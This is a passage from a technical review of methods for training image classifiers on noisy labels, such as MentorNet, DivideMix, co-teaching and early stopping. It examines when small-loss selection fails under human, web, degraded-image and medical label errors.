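*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) multiplies each example's loss by a weight between 0 and 1, instead of using a cut-off that gives full weight to an example just below it and discards one just above it. In the simpler version, a formula sets the weight to 1 for losses up to λ₁ and 0 for losses above λ₁ + λ₂, and the weight falls linearly between them. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 2, a loss of 0.105 gets a weight of 1, a loss of 1.5 gets 0.5, and a loss of 2.303 gets about 0.1. In the other version, a second network, the MentorNet, computes the weight from the example's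 loss, how that loss compares with a running average of recent losses, the given label, and how far training has progressed. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose true labels they knew, to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomized, a 101-layer network reached 69% accuracy with ordinary training, 77% with the formula and 89% with the trained MentorNet. The same MentorNet raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 45% to 68%, although it had been trained with true labels only from CIFAR-10. It had learned how the losses of wrong labels behave under uniform random noise, which both datasets had.

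*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimates the probability that each label is correct. After every epoch, it fits two overlapping bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture model, to the losses of all training examples. The curve with the lower average represents correct labels, and the probability that a label is correct is the probability that its loss came from that curve. If this is at least 0.5, DivideMix keeps the label but blends it with the network's own prediction, so that a label with a probability of 0.7 counts for 70% of the target. Below 0.5, it keeps the image but replaces the label with a guess averaged over two networks. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division of the data. The method doesn't need the noise rate, but it needs the losses to form two groups. They failed to do so on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, where the errors label deer as horses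 or swap cats and dogs. After ten epochs of ordinary training, the network was so confident that most losses were close to zero, and the mixture model couldn't separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalized confident predictions during those ten epochs, which spread the losses out. DivideMix then reached 93.4% accuracy at its best epoch, against 85.0% for ordinary training.

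DivideMix also allows a cleaner test of how much a second network helps. Li, Socher and Hoi compared one network from a jointly trained pair with a network that divided the data by its own losses. On CIFAR-10, the network from the pair was better in all five noise settings, but only by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from other parts of the method, including its use of images whose labels it had discarded.

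### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps all the examples and limits the training time, while small-loss selection keeps training and limits the examples.

The earlier example of 100 dogs, 20 of them labelled "cat", shows that small-loss selection can be used for somewhat longer than early stopping, but only until memorization is complete. At t = 5 the model classifies all the dogs correctly, and the squared losses are 0.07 for those labelled "dog" and 1.16 for those labelled "cat", so either method would work. By t = 100 the model classifies the twenty mislabelled dogs as "cat", and it's too late for early stopping. But their loss is 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the other dogs, so ranking by loss would still pick out the wrong labels. By t = 500 both losses are below 0.0001, and the ordinary fluctuations of a real network would hide the difference.

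The decline that early stopping avoids can be steep. Li, Socher and Hoi trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way for 300 epochs and reported both its best test accuracy in any epoch and its average over the last ten:

| Labels replaced at random | Best epoch | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 16.8% |

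Finding the best epoch this way requires the test images' true labels, so the middle column is an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve. Jiang and colleagues noted that stopping early might improve their results, but they compared fully trained networks because the stopping time is hard to choose in advance.

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, made the comparison with co-teaching that the original experiments lacked. They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 under 13 combinations of noise type and rate, and chose the best epoch by accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. At their best epochs, ordinary training beat co-teaching in ten of the 13 settings. It reached 83.20% against 78.18% with 40% pair noise, and 78.13% against 65.76% with 70% of the labels replaced at random. But co-teaching's accuracy usually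 fell much less after the best epoch. With 50% of the labels replaced, co-teaching was still at 85.09% at the last epoch, while the ordinary network had dropped from 84.85% to 55.24%. Much of co-teaching's benefit is therefore that it limits the loss of accuracy when people don't know when to stop training.

Whether continued training makes a network worse depends on the network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, all correctly labelled, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing about an automobile predicts its label, so the share of automobiles for which a network predicts the assigned label shows how much it has memorized. They measured this share and the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

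As expected, the test error of small and shallow networks, and of models with fixed features, fell at first and then rose as the models memorized the automobiles' random labels. The larger and deeper convolutional networks showed almost no late rise. They reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and early stopping brought no visible benefit. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report the same pattern with randomized labels for cats and dogs instead of automobiles, and with cross-entropy and other standard training methods. They hypothesize that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy don't benefit from early stopping even when much of the data is mislabelled.

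That is hard to reconcile with the declines above. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, a 28-layer network lost 4.5 points between its best and last epochs with only 10% of the labels replaced. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová had a similar share of wrong labels, since half of the random labels on cats and dogs would be correct by chance. But they used two classes instead of ten, far fewer images and different training settings, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. So far, the hypothesis is well supported on their task, but there are counterexamples on the standard task.

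They also solved a simplified model exactly. Its features are fixed, as in the earlier derivation of how fast residuals shrink, and its behaviour depends on the similarities between examples. When the inputs have many dimensions, the table of similarities splits into two parts. The first, of strength μ₁², reflects how closely the directions of the inputs match, and it lets the model learn the shared rule. The second, of strength μ⋆², makes each example similar only to itself, which lets the model fit a single label while hardly changing its predictions elsewhere. The dog example had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two photographs and an extra 0.5 between each photograph and itself.

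If a share ε of the labels comes from coin tosses, early stopping helps exactly when μ₁/μ⋆ is greater than

c(ε) = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

This threshold is 1.03 for ε = 0.1 and 0.55 for ε = 0.4, so more models benefit from stopping early when more labels are random. Above the threshold, the model has to distort the shared part to fit the random labels, which makes its predictions on new inputs worse. Below it, the test error falls until the model has fitted every label, but the final error is higher than it could be because the shared part is too weak. At the threshold, a model trained to the end has a lower test error than any other model of this kind at any stopping time. The amount of data doesn't change the threshold, but it does change how much stopping early can help. For a ratio of 0.73, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot gains from stopping early of only a few tenths of a percentage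 point.

The theory doesn't explain how a deep network would develop similarities of this kind, and it covers only labels that are random with respect to the input. It also doesn't help with small-loss selection. A large network that has fitted every random automobile label may still classify new cats and dogs well, but its losses on the automobiles are then as low as its losses on the correctly labelled images. Good accuracy at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the losses still separate correct labels from wrong ones.

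### When the ranking is correct

The argument for trusting a small loss has so far been based on timing. Gui and colleagues argue instead from the loss a network would have if it had learned everything about the labels that can be predicted from the inputs and had memorized nothing.

Take a single input x, such as a dog photograph, and let q_k be the probability that its given label is k. If the network assigns probability p_k to each label, its expected cross-entropy loss on this input is

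−Σ_k q_k ln p_k

The expected loss is smallest when p_k = q_k for every k. It exceeds its value at p = q by Σ_k q_k ln(q_k/p_k), which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Suppose annotators label such a photograph "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 20% of the time. If a network outputs 0.8 for "dog", its expected loss is 0.50. The expected loss rises to 0.59 at an output of 0.6, and to 0.93 at 0.99, where each "cat" label has a loss of 4.6. The best predictor of the given labels therefore outputs p(given label | x), the actual probability of each label for that input.

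Under class-conditional noise, the error probabilities form a table called the transition matrix T, where T_ij is the chance that an example of class i gets the label j. For an example whose true class is i, the best predictor outputs row i of T. If the example's given label is j, its loss is −ln T_ij.

Among the examples labelled "cat", the real cats have a loss of −ln T_cat,cat and the mislabelled dogs have a loss of −ln T_dog,cat. The real cats have the lower loss only if a cat is more likely to keep its label than a dog is to be labelled "cat". The same must hold for every other class that annotators confuse with cats. For small loss to mark the correct examples under every label, each diagonal entry in the table has to be the largest in its column.

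Gui and colleagues also require each diagonal entry to be the largest in its row, and they call a matrix that meets both requirements diagonally dominant. The row condition means examples of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any other single label. Early stopping depends on this condition because it determines whether the best predictor's most probable answer is the true class. The loss comparison uses only the column condition.

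In a made-up example, images of cats keep their correct label 40% of the time and are labelled "dog" or "fox" 30% of the time each. Images of lynxes keep theirs 55% of the time and are otherwise labelled "cat". The row condition holds for both animals, so a network stopped near the best fit would recognize both correctly. But among the images labelled "cat", the real cats have a loss of 0.916 and the lynxes 0.799, so small-loss selection would keep the mislabelled lynxes first.

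Pair noise shows the condition at its simplest. Each class keeps its label with probability 1 − r and otherwise takes the label of one other class. The table gives the losses under the best predictor, with uniform noise over ten classes for comparison:

| Noise | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Pair noise, 20% wrong | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Pair noise, 45% wrong | 0.598 | 0.799 |
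| Pair noise, 50% wrong | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Pair noise, 60% wrong | 0.916 | 0.511 |
| Uniform noise, 60% wrong | 0.916 | 2.708 |

At a 45% error rate the ranking is still correct, and a method that keeps the lowest 55% of losses would keep exactly the correct labels. At 60% the ranking inverts, and a method that uses the true noise rate to keep the lowest 40% would select only wrong labels. Uniform noise at the same rate doesn't invert the ranking, because the errors are spread over nine labels and each of them is rare. Whether small-loss selection works therefore depends on how common a particular wrong label is compared with the correct one, rather than on the overall error rate.

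Gui and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at noise rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. With uniform noise, the losses of correct and wrong labels were fairly well separated at all four rates. With pair noise, correct labels generally had smaller losses at 30% and 40%, but at 50% and 60% many wrong labels had smaller losses than correct ones.

The theorem compares only examples with the same given label, but Co-teaching ranks a whole batch together, which can rank examples wrongly even when the matrix is diagonally dominant. If the mislabelled lynxes in the example were labelled "fox" instead of "cat", and foxes nearly always kept their own label, the ranking within each label would be right. But the lynxes labelled "fox" would still have a loss of 0.799, so a single cut-off would discard correctly labelled cats, which have a loss of 0.916, before them. Gui and colleagues therefore rank the examples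 separately for each given label. They also average each example's loss over all epochs, because losses in a single epoch fluctuate a lot.

### How accurate the selections are

No real network is the best predictor. On a finite training set, a large network passes near it at most for a while, after it has learned the shared patterns and before it has memorized the rest. Gui and colleagues therefore ask how far the network's probabilities may be from the best ones before the ranking can fail. For examples labelled k, a correct label is certain to have a lower loss than a wrong one from class i if every probability is off by less than

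½(T_kk − T_ik)

With 45% pair noise, the tolerance is ½(0.55 − 0.45) = 0.05, so errors of more than five percentage points in the network's probabilities could reverse the order. With 20% pair noise, the tolerance is 0.30.

They also measured how many of the labels that co-teaching selected were correct. Their uniform noise replaces a label with a random one of the ten classes, which is sometimes the correct one, so 50% replacement makes 45% of the labels wrong. In the table below, the figures in the last column are their measurements on CIFAR-10, and the tolerance follows from the formula:

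| Noise | Correct labels in the data | Tolerance | Correct labels in co-teaching's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10% replaced | 91% | 0.45 | 98.58% |
| Pair, 10% | 90% | 0.40 | 98.01% |
| Uniform, 30% replaced | 73% | 0.35 | 95.32% |
| Pair, 20% | 80% | 0.30 | 95.61% |
| Uniform, 50% replaced | 55% | 0.25 | 92.25% |
| Pair, 30% | 70% | 0.20 | 93.42% |
| Uniform, 70% replaced | 37% | 0.15 | 85.32% |
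| Pair, 40% | 60% | 0.10 | 81.36% |
| Uniform, 90% replaced | 19% | 0.05 | 32.68% |

Apart from two small reversals, the selections get worse as the tolerance shrinks. The amount of noise alone predicts their quality less well. The selection is better under 70% uniform replacement, where only 37% of the labels are correct, than under 40% pair noise, where 60% are correct. Diagonal dominance also isn't enough in practice. It holds in the last row, but the tolerance there is so small that two thirds of the selected labels are wrong, and the network trained with co-teaching was hardly better than guessing.

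Even when 81.36% of the selected examples have correct labels, the selection contains many errors. With 40% pair noise, co-teaching keeps 60 of every 100 examples, of which about 49 have correct labels and 11 have wrong ones. It therefore keeps more than a quarter of the wrong labels and discards nearly a fifth of the correct ones.

The two changes Gui and colleagues proposed helped under different kinds of noise. Averaging losses over epochs helped most on CIFAR-10 with 90% uniform replacement, where 46.72% of the selected labels were correct, against 32.68% for co-teaching. Ranking examples separately within each given label helped most where some classes had more errors than others. They tested this with structured noise, which relabels trucks as "automobile", birds as "airplane" and deer as "horse", swaps cats and dogs, and leaves the other classes unchanged. At a rate of 40%, 90.58%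 of the selected labels were correct with co-teaching, 91.98% with losses averaged over epochs, and 94.96% when they also ranked each label's examples separately. With 40% pair noise, where all classes are equally noisy, the separate ranking added less than 0.1 percentage points.

Selection also improved as they increased the training data from a quarter of the noisy images to a half, three quarters and all of them. The gap between the average losses of correct and wrong labels grew, and so did the share of correct labels in the selection. They attribute this to the network getting closer to the best predictor.

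### When the supervisor's labels are fully predictable

The first step of the derivation, that the best predictor outputs p(given label | x), holds for any kind of label error. The derivation assumes class-conditional noise only afterwards, when it replaces that probability with row i of the transition matrix. Gui and colleagues leave input-dependent noise to future work, but the first step is enough to settle one important case of it.

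A deterministic supervisor always gives the same label to the same input. Examples include an annotator who follows a fixed rule and a small language model that labels every question with its most probable answer. For such a supervisor, p(given label | x) is 1 for the label it gives and 0 for all others. The best predictor outputs these probabilities, so its loss is −ln 1 = 0 on every example, whether the label is right or wrong, and loss cannot rank the examples.

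This can't be seen in the transition matrix. If 20% of dogs are indoors, the annotator who labels every indoor dog "cat" labels 80% of dogs correctly and 20% as "cat". If cats always keep their label, the matrix is diagonally dominant by a wide margin. Under class-conditional noise with the same matrix, the best predictor's loss would be 0.223 on dogs labelled "dog" and 1.609 on dogs labelled "cat". Here both losses are zero, because the background of the photograph completely determines which label a dog gets. Checking that the matrix is diagonally dominant is therefore not enough, because the errors also have to be unpredictable from the input once the true class is known.

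An annotator's mistakes can also be consistent without being fully deterministic. If the annotator labels indoor dogs "cat" only 70% of the time, the best predictor has a loss of 0.357 on the wrong labels for these images and 1.204 on the correct ones. Small-loss selection therefore selects the wrong labels over the correct ones, as it does with 60% pair noise, even though most dogs in the dataset are labeled correctly.

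As a network gets closer to the best predictor, the gap in loss between correct and wrong labels widens under class-conditional noise that meets the condition, which is why more data helped Gui and colleagues. With a deterministic supervisor, the gap closes instead. Co-teaching would still discard its fixed share of each batch, but the discarded examples would be those the network had been slowest to fit, such as correctly labeled dogs of rare breeds. A second network, MentorNet's weights and DivideMix's two curves can't restore the gap, since all of them start from the same losses.

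Before the network reaches the best fit, the losses can still differ because it learns some patterns sooner than others. With random noise, the wrong labels have high losses until the network memorizes them one by one, because it can't predict the errors. With a deterministic supervisor, the wrong labels have high losses only until the network learns the supervisor's rule, so only learning speed can separate them from the correct labels. Their losses are higher only if the rule behind them takes longer to learn than the truth.

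## Label errors made by people, web searches and degraded inputs

Errors made by people, search engines and other models mostly depend on the input, and fall between purely random errors and errors that follow a fixed rule. With such errors, small-loss selection can keep a wrong label because it is easy for the network to predict, or discard a correct one because the example is rare or hard. Test accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two failures, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

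### Human annotators

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The true labels were already known, so the errors could be counted. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9.03% of the time. A third version uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which makes 40.21% of the labels wrong. Constructing this version requires the true labels, so it is a stress test that an annotation project would not produce. In CIFAR-100N, where one worker labelled each image, 40.20% of the labels are wrong.

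In most errors, people confuse classes that look alike, such as trucks and automobiles. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100N, one wrong label was more common than the correct one. Human labels can therefore violate Gui and colleagues' requirement that the correct label be the most common one in each class. Some errors are debatable. For example, when an image shows a man holding up a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

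The errors also depend on the image itself, not only on its true class. Wei and colleagues split each class into five groups of similar images and compared how often each group received each label. The frequencies differed between groups far more than chance would explain if only the class mattered.

To measure how much this lowers accuracy, they also generated random errors that matched the human error rate for each pair of classes, and trained the same 34-layer network on both sets of labels. The table gives test accuracy with the human labels and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher it was with the synthetic ones. Co-teaching+ is a variant of co-teaching that updates the two networks only on examples where their predictions differ.

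| Label set | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching+ | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.03% | 87.77% (4.35) | 90.61% (0.89) | 95.01% (−0.01) |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.23% | 85.02% (6.01) | 89.70% (0.92) | 95.16% (0.44) |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40.21% | 77.69% (9.00) | 83.26% (2.63) | 92.56% (0.29) |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 55.50% (1.20) | 57.88% (−0.61) | 71.13% (0.65) |

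Human errors on CIFAR-10 considerably harmed ordinary training but harmed the selection methods much less. The regularization method of Liu and colleagues did 1.64 points better on the worst human labels than on the synthetic ones. Since the method only preserves a network's early predictions, those predictions must still have been mostly right. On CIFAR-100N the gap nearly disappears although the error rate is just as high, and it isn't clear why.

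Wei and colleagues also counted, throughout training, the images for which the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. The network reached this confidence more easily with human labels than with synthetic ones. They explain that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, where the wrong label matches something visible. They call such images memorized, but the network could also be confident because it has learned a pattern that many mislabelled images share, reflecting a mistake the workers often make. The result compares two kinds of wrong label, so it doesn't imply that the network fits wrong human labels before correct ones. If it did, DivideMix could hardly have reached 92.56% accuracy.

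### Web images

An image collected from the web may belong to none of the classes. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, distinguish three kinds of high-loss example: correctly labelled but hard images, mislabelled images that belong to another of the classes, and images that belong to none of them. They argue that the first two kinds can still make a network more robust. Ranking examples by loss does not separate the three kinds, so small-loss selection discards them all.

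Most web datasets have true labels for only a small checked subset, if any, which makes it hard to compare web errors with random ones at the same rate. For Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 classes, the usual estimate is that 38% of the labels are wrong. To make the comparison possible, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced versions of two image datasets in which real wrong labels replace synthetic ones, at rates from 0% to 80%. Wei and colleagues object that this human intervention may disturb the original pattern of errors. This is a weakness of the design because a pattern in the errors could make them easy to learn.

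### Labels given to degraded images

Islam and colleagues turned their degraded photographs into a benchmark called CILN. They damaged CIFAR-10 images in one of 15 ways at three levels of severity and had four classifiers label them. For each image, they used the label from one classifier picked at random. Between 8.3% and 75.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the damage. They then trained new networks on these labels, with either the original or the damaged photographs, and tested them on undamaged ones.

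The results were compared with an older benchmark rather than with random label errors. In that benchmark, weak classifiers label undamaged photographs. The accuracies below are for networks trained on the original photographs.

| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
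| Weak classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

When about 10% of the labels were wrong, co-teaching did slightly better than ordinary training for both sources of error. When nearly half were wrong, it still did slightly better on the weak classifiers' errors but about 16 points worse on errors caused by low contrast or Gaussian noise (random changes to the pixels).

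The DivideMix figures are weaker evidence, because something other than the structure of the errors probably lowered the method's accuracy. Even with mild frost, DivideMix scored 13 points below ordinary training, whereas it reached 95.01% in Wei and colleagues' experiments with a similar share of human errors.

Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong labels that match the damaged images. If noise makes a bird look like a frog, the label "frog" is plausible for that image and easy to fit. This can only be part of the explanation. The original photographs lack the damage that made the labels plausible, yet under Gaussian noise co-teaching did just as badly with them (44.9%) as with the damaged images (44.7%). Under severe loss of contrast, co-teaching did do worse with the damaged images than with the originals, falling to 22.1%.

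Their other finding, that the errors are concentrated in a few labels they call attractor classes, probably explains more. Under moderate Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24.1% of the images with that label showed frogs. The largest such increase for the weak classifiers was eight points.

A rough calculation shows how this could distort a loss ranking. If the ten classes are equally common, about 32% of the images end up with the label "frog". A network that has learned only how common each label is gives "frog" a probability of 0.32 on every photograph, so every image with that label has a loss of 1.14. The other nine labels average 7.6% of the images each, with a loss of about 2.6. The ranking would put all the "frog" labels first, although three quarters of them are wrong. Real networks soon learn more than this, but co-teaching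 starts to discard examples in the first epochs and trains on what it keeps.

Co-teaching's accuracy can differ widely even when label errors depend on the image to a similar degree. Islam and colleagues measured this dependence as the distance between each image's label probabilities and the average for its class, which is zero under class-conditional noise. The value was 0.152 for the weak classifiers at 47.8% noise and 0.140 for severe loss of contrast, but co-teaching was 23 points less accurate with the loss of contrast.

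All these failures occur in settings with heavy damage, whereas the ten settings whose labels were most similar to human ones all used mild weather effects or mild digital changes such as brightness. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that concentrated errors can make co-teaching fail, but weaker evidence of how often human annotators make such errors.

### Medical images and rare classes

The second failure, in which selection discards correct labels, is clearest in Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They tested ten methods on seven medical datasets, some with synthetic label errors and some with real ones. For their input-dependent noise, they drew each image's chance of a wrong label at random around a chosen rate, then used a trained network to determine which wrong labels were most likely for that image. The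 image's content therefore affected which wrong label it got, but not whether it was mislabelled.

On PathMNIST, a set of about 90,000 tissue images in nine classes of similar size, plausible wrong labels did much more harm to early stopping than to co-teaching's small-loss selection. At a noise rate of 50%, ordinary training reached 93.82% at its best epoch with random errors but only 76.63% with input-dependent ones. Co-teaching reached 92.78% with random errors and 91.93% with input-dependent ones. There were slightly fewer random errors, because a replaced label could by chance be the correct one.

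DermaMNIST, with 7,008 training images of skin lesions, has seven classes of very different sizes. At 20% input-dependent noise, ordinary training averaged 79.97% accuracy over the last five epochs and co-teaching 73.08%. Early in training, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two small classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. These examples had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. In the largest class, co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images, but also many mislabelled ones with low losses. At 50% noise, co-teaching did better than ordinary training, with 65.65% against 55.43%, because ordinary training had fitted so many wrong labels by the final epochs.

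The condition of Gui and colleagues does not predict the problem here. At 20% noise, an image keeps its correct label with a probability of about 0.8, whatever its class. The best predictor would have a loss of about 0.22 on correct labels, including those of rare classes, and at least 1.6 on typical wrong ones. But co-teaching ranks the examples long before the network is close to the best predictor, when the network has not yet learned the classes with few images. Once co-teaching discards those images, the network no longer trains on them, so their losses are unlikely to fall.

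Ma and colleagues confirmed the role of class size by removing images from PathMNIST until its largest class had 100 times as many as its smallest. On the balanced version with 20% noise, co-teaching was more accurate than ordinary training in every class. On the imbalanced version, it was still more accurate overall but less accurate on the small classes.

They also used three datasets with real label errors, but didn't compare these errors with random noise at the same rate. In DRTiD, community health workers had graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, and expert consensus provided the true grades. At its best epoch, ordinary training reached 61.46%, co-teaching 48.18% and DivideMix 53.64%. Co-teaching failed completely on the last two grades. It also did worse than ordinary training on Kaggle DR+, another set of retinal photographs, and on CheXpert, a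 set of chest X-rays with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports. These datasets combine label errors, unequal classes and hard images, so the results don't isolate the effect of the errors.

On CheXpert it was also hard to choose when to stop training. Ordinary training reached 43.07% at its best epoch, but choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out noisy labels gave only 34.31%. This was worse than training to the end, which averaged 37.08% over the last five epochs. On DRTiD the same method worked well and gave 59.36%, about two points below the best epoch.

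### Alternatives to a single loss ranking

Researchers have proposed several replacements for a single loss ranking over all examples, and each relies on an assumption of its own.

Ranking examples separately for each given label, as Gui and colleagues do, protects rare classes because their examples are no longer ranked against those of common classes. But a method that keeps the same share of examples for every label assumes that all labels are about equally reliable, which is not true of the attractor classes. With Gaussian noise, 50.8% of all labels were correct, but only 24.1% of the "frog" labels were. Given the shares above, about 63% of the other labels must have been correct. Even with perfect ranking, keeping the best 50.8% of examples for each label would admit more wrong than correct "frog" labels and discard correct labels from the other classes.

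Ma and colleagues instead adjust the threshold to the size of each class. They applied this to DISC, a method that selects examples by the network's confidence and corrects some of the labels it rejects. DISC's accuracy on DRTiD, measured over the last five epochs, rose from 45.22% to 57.18%, compared with 46.36% for ordinary training. They also changed the loss and the early phase of training, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the thresholds. The thresholds also depend on the given labels to show which classes are rare, but mislabeled images make an attractor class look larger than it is and the classes they belong to look smaller.

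Sun and colleagues adjust their thresholds for each class during training and object to discarding a fixed share of every batch. With 40% random errors, a batch of 128 images contains 51 wrong labels on average, but the actual number typically differs from this by five or six. A fixed cut-off would therefore put several labels on the wrong side even if the ranking were perfect.

Gui and colleagues' other change was to average each example's loss over epochs. This assumes that wrong labels have higher losses over most of training, rather than at one particular moment. It works for wrong labels that the network memorizes late. But if the wrong labels follow a pattern that the network learns early, their average loss is low too. Averaging also doesn't stop the method from discarding a rare, correctly labeled example whose loss has been high from the start.

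Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, designed a method for such examples. A high loss can mean that the label is wrong, or that the example belongs to a rare group and the network has hardly trained on it. To tell these apart, their method occasionally selects examples with high losses and observes whether the losses fall. In one version it ranks examples by

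score = average loss − c · √(ln(4t) / n)

where t is the number of recent losses in the average, n is how often the method has selected the example, and c collects the remaining terms, including a constant tuned on held-out noisy labels. The examples with the lowest scores are selected. With t = 10 and c = 0.2, an example selected ten times has 0.12 subtracted from its average loss, while one selected only once has 0.38 subtracted. The method also removes outliers before averaging. A second version keeps them but dampens large losses, so that a loss of 5 counts as 2.9 while a loss of 0.1 hardly changes.

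The gains under input-dependent noise were modest. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the second version reached 82.03%, against 79.92% for co-teaching. With 40% noise the figures were 73.67% and 73.29%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Clothing1M the second version reached 71.37% at its best epoch, against 69.37% for co-teaching, but Xia and colleagues ran this experiment only once and didn't report a result for ordinary training.

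The method helped much more with rare classes. Xia and colleagues removed 99% of the MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4, which leaves these digits with about 1% of the data, and added 10% class-conditional noise. Labels of the rare digits made up 0.09% of co-teaching's selection and 0.60% of theirs, and test accuracy was almost 30 points higher than with any of the other selection methods they tried. (The percentages count given labels, so some of the selected ones may be wrong.)

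The method assumes that, once the network has trained on both, the loss falls more slowly on a wrong label than on a correct one. This is reasonable for a mislabelled image that has nothing in common with others that have the same label. But if many images share the same mistake, training on a few of them lowers the loss on all of them, and the trial would count in favour of the wrong label.

Another approach compares an image's label with those of similar images. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, train a network on the noisy labels, use its internal features to find each image's nearest neighbours, and compute the share of neighbours with a different label. The number of neighbours is the square root of the number of images with the given label, or about 71 for a label with 5,000 images and nine for one with 80, so an image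 in a rare class needs fewer similar images to support its label. They combine the share of differing neighbours with the image's distance from the nearest cluster centre and, in one variant, with its average prediction error compared with that of other images with the same label. A mixture model then divides the images into two groups without a preset error rate. Sun and colleagues use a more lenient rule that accepts a label if either the image itself or its neighbours give enough support.

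These methods assume that correctly labelled images form dense groups with matching labels, while wrong labels are isolated. Random errors fit this assumption. For example, an image of a dog labelled "truck" among dogs mostly labelled "dog" disagrees with nearly all its neighbours. Fang and colleagues tested their method only on random errors, at rates from 5% to 40%. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it found at least 98% of the wrong labels at the 40% rate. That figure doesn't measure how many correct labels it also removed.

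Human errors are a harder test because similar images often get the same wrong label. Among the shrews in CIFAR-100N, one wrong label is more common than the correct one. Where those images lie close together, a correctly labelled shrew has more neighbours with a different label than a mislabelled one does. If an annotator labels every indoor dog "cat", an indoor dog's nearest neighbours are likely to be other indoor dogs with the same wrong label, so comparing their labels shows almost no disagreement. The features aren't an independent check either, because they come from a network trained on the same labels, which may have learned to place indoor dogs among the cats.

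## Why simple, consistent errors are learned as fast as the truth

When a supervisor's errors follow a rule, small-loss selection can work only if the network learns the truth faster than it learns that rule. Whether it does depends largely on how simple, consistent and salient the errors are.

### What sets the learning speed

An error is simple if a short rule on the input determines it. For example, a supervisor who grades answers as good or bad might call every answer above 200 words good. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs when a classifier uses only that feature. A threshold at 200 words needs one piece. If the supervisor instead called answers good when they had 100 to 200 words or more than 300, the boundary would need three.

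An error is consistent if similar inputs get the same wrong label. If an annotator labels each indoor dog by tossing a coin, the errors are easy to locate but inconsistent. An annotator who labels every husky "wolf" makes consistent errors, even though recognizing a husky takes a complicated function of the pixels.

An error is salient if the student already represents the feature behind it strongly. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) varied salience by changing the size of a square patch in the corner of MNIST images. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the patch appeared on 95% of the low digits but only 5% of the high ones. A one-pixel patch predicts the label as well as a 7×7-pixel patch, and the rule is equally simple. But the larger patch was easier for a network to learn, by their measure of how easily it can learn a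 feature.

The three properties affect different parts of the earlier formula, in which the residual along a direction shrinks as exp(−λt). If m examples share a feature that adds s to the similarity between any two of them, the direction that moves their outputs together has a λ of about m × s. For the 100 dogs, m × s was 100 × 0.5 = 50, which is nearly all of the λ of 50.5.

Greater salience raises s. For example, in a model that works directly on pixels, a 7×7 patch adds 49 times as much to the similarity of two patched images as a single pixel of the same brightness.

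A simple error rule usually needs fewer directions than a complex one. If one feature determines the error, the whole pattern can lie along one direction that the network learns quickly. A rule that depends on several ranges or combinations of features is usually spread over several directions, many of which the network learns more slowly.

The more consistently an annotator makes an error, the more of the labels the shared direction accounts for. Suppose "dog" is +1 and "cat" is −1. If the annotator labels all twenty indoor dogs "cat", their average label is −1, and the shared direction accounts for their labels completely. If the annotator makes this mistake only 70% of the time, the average is −0.4, and the network has to memorize how each dog's label differs from that average.

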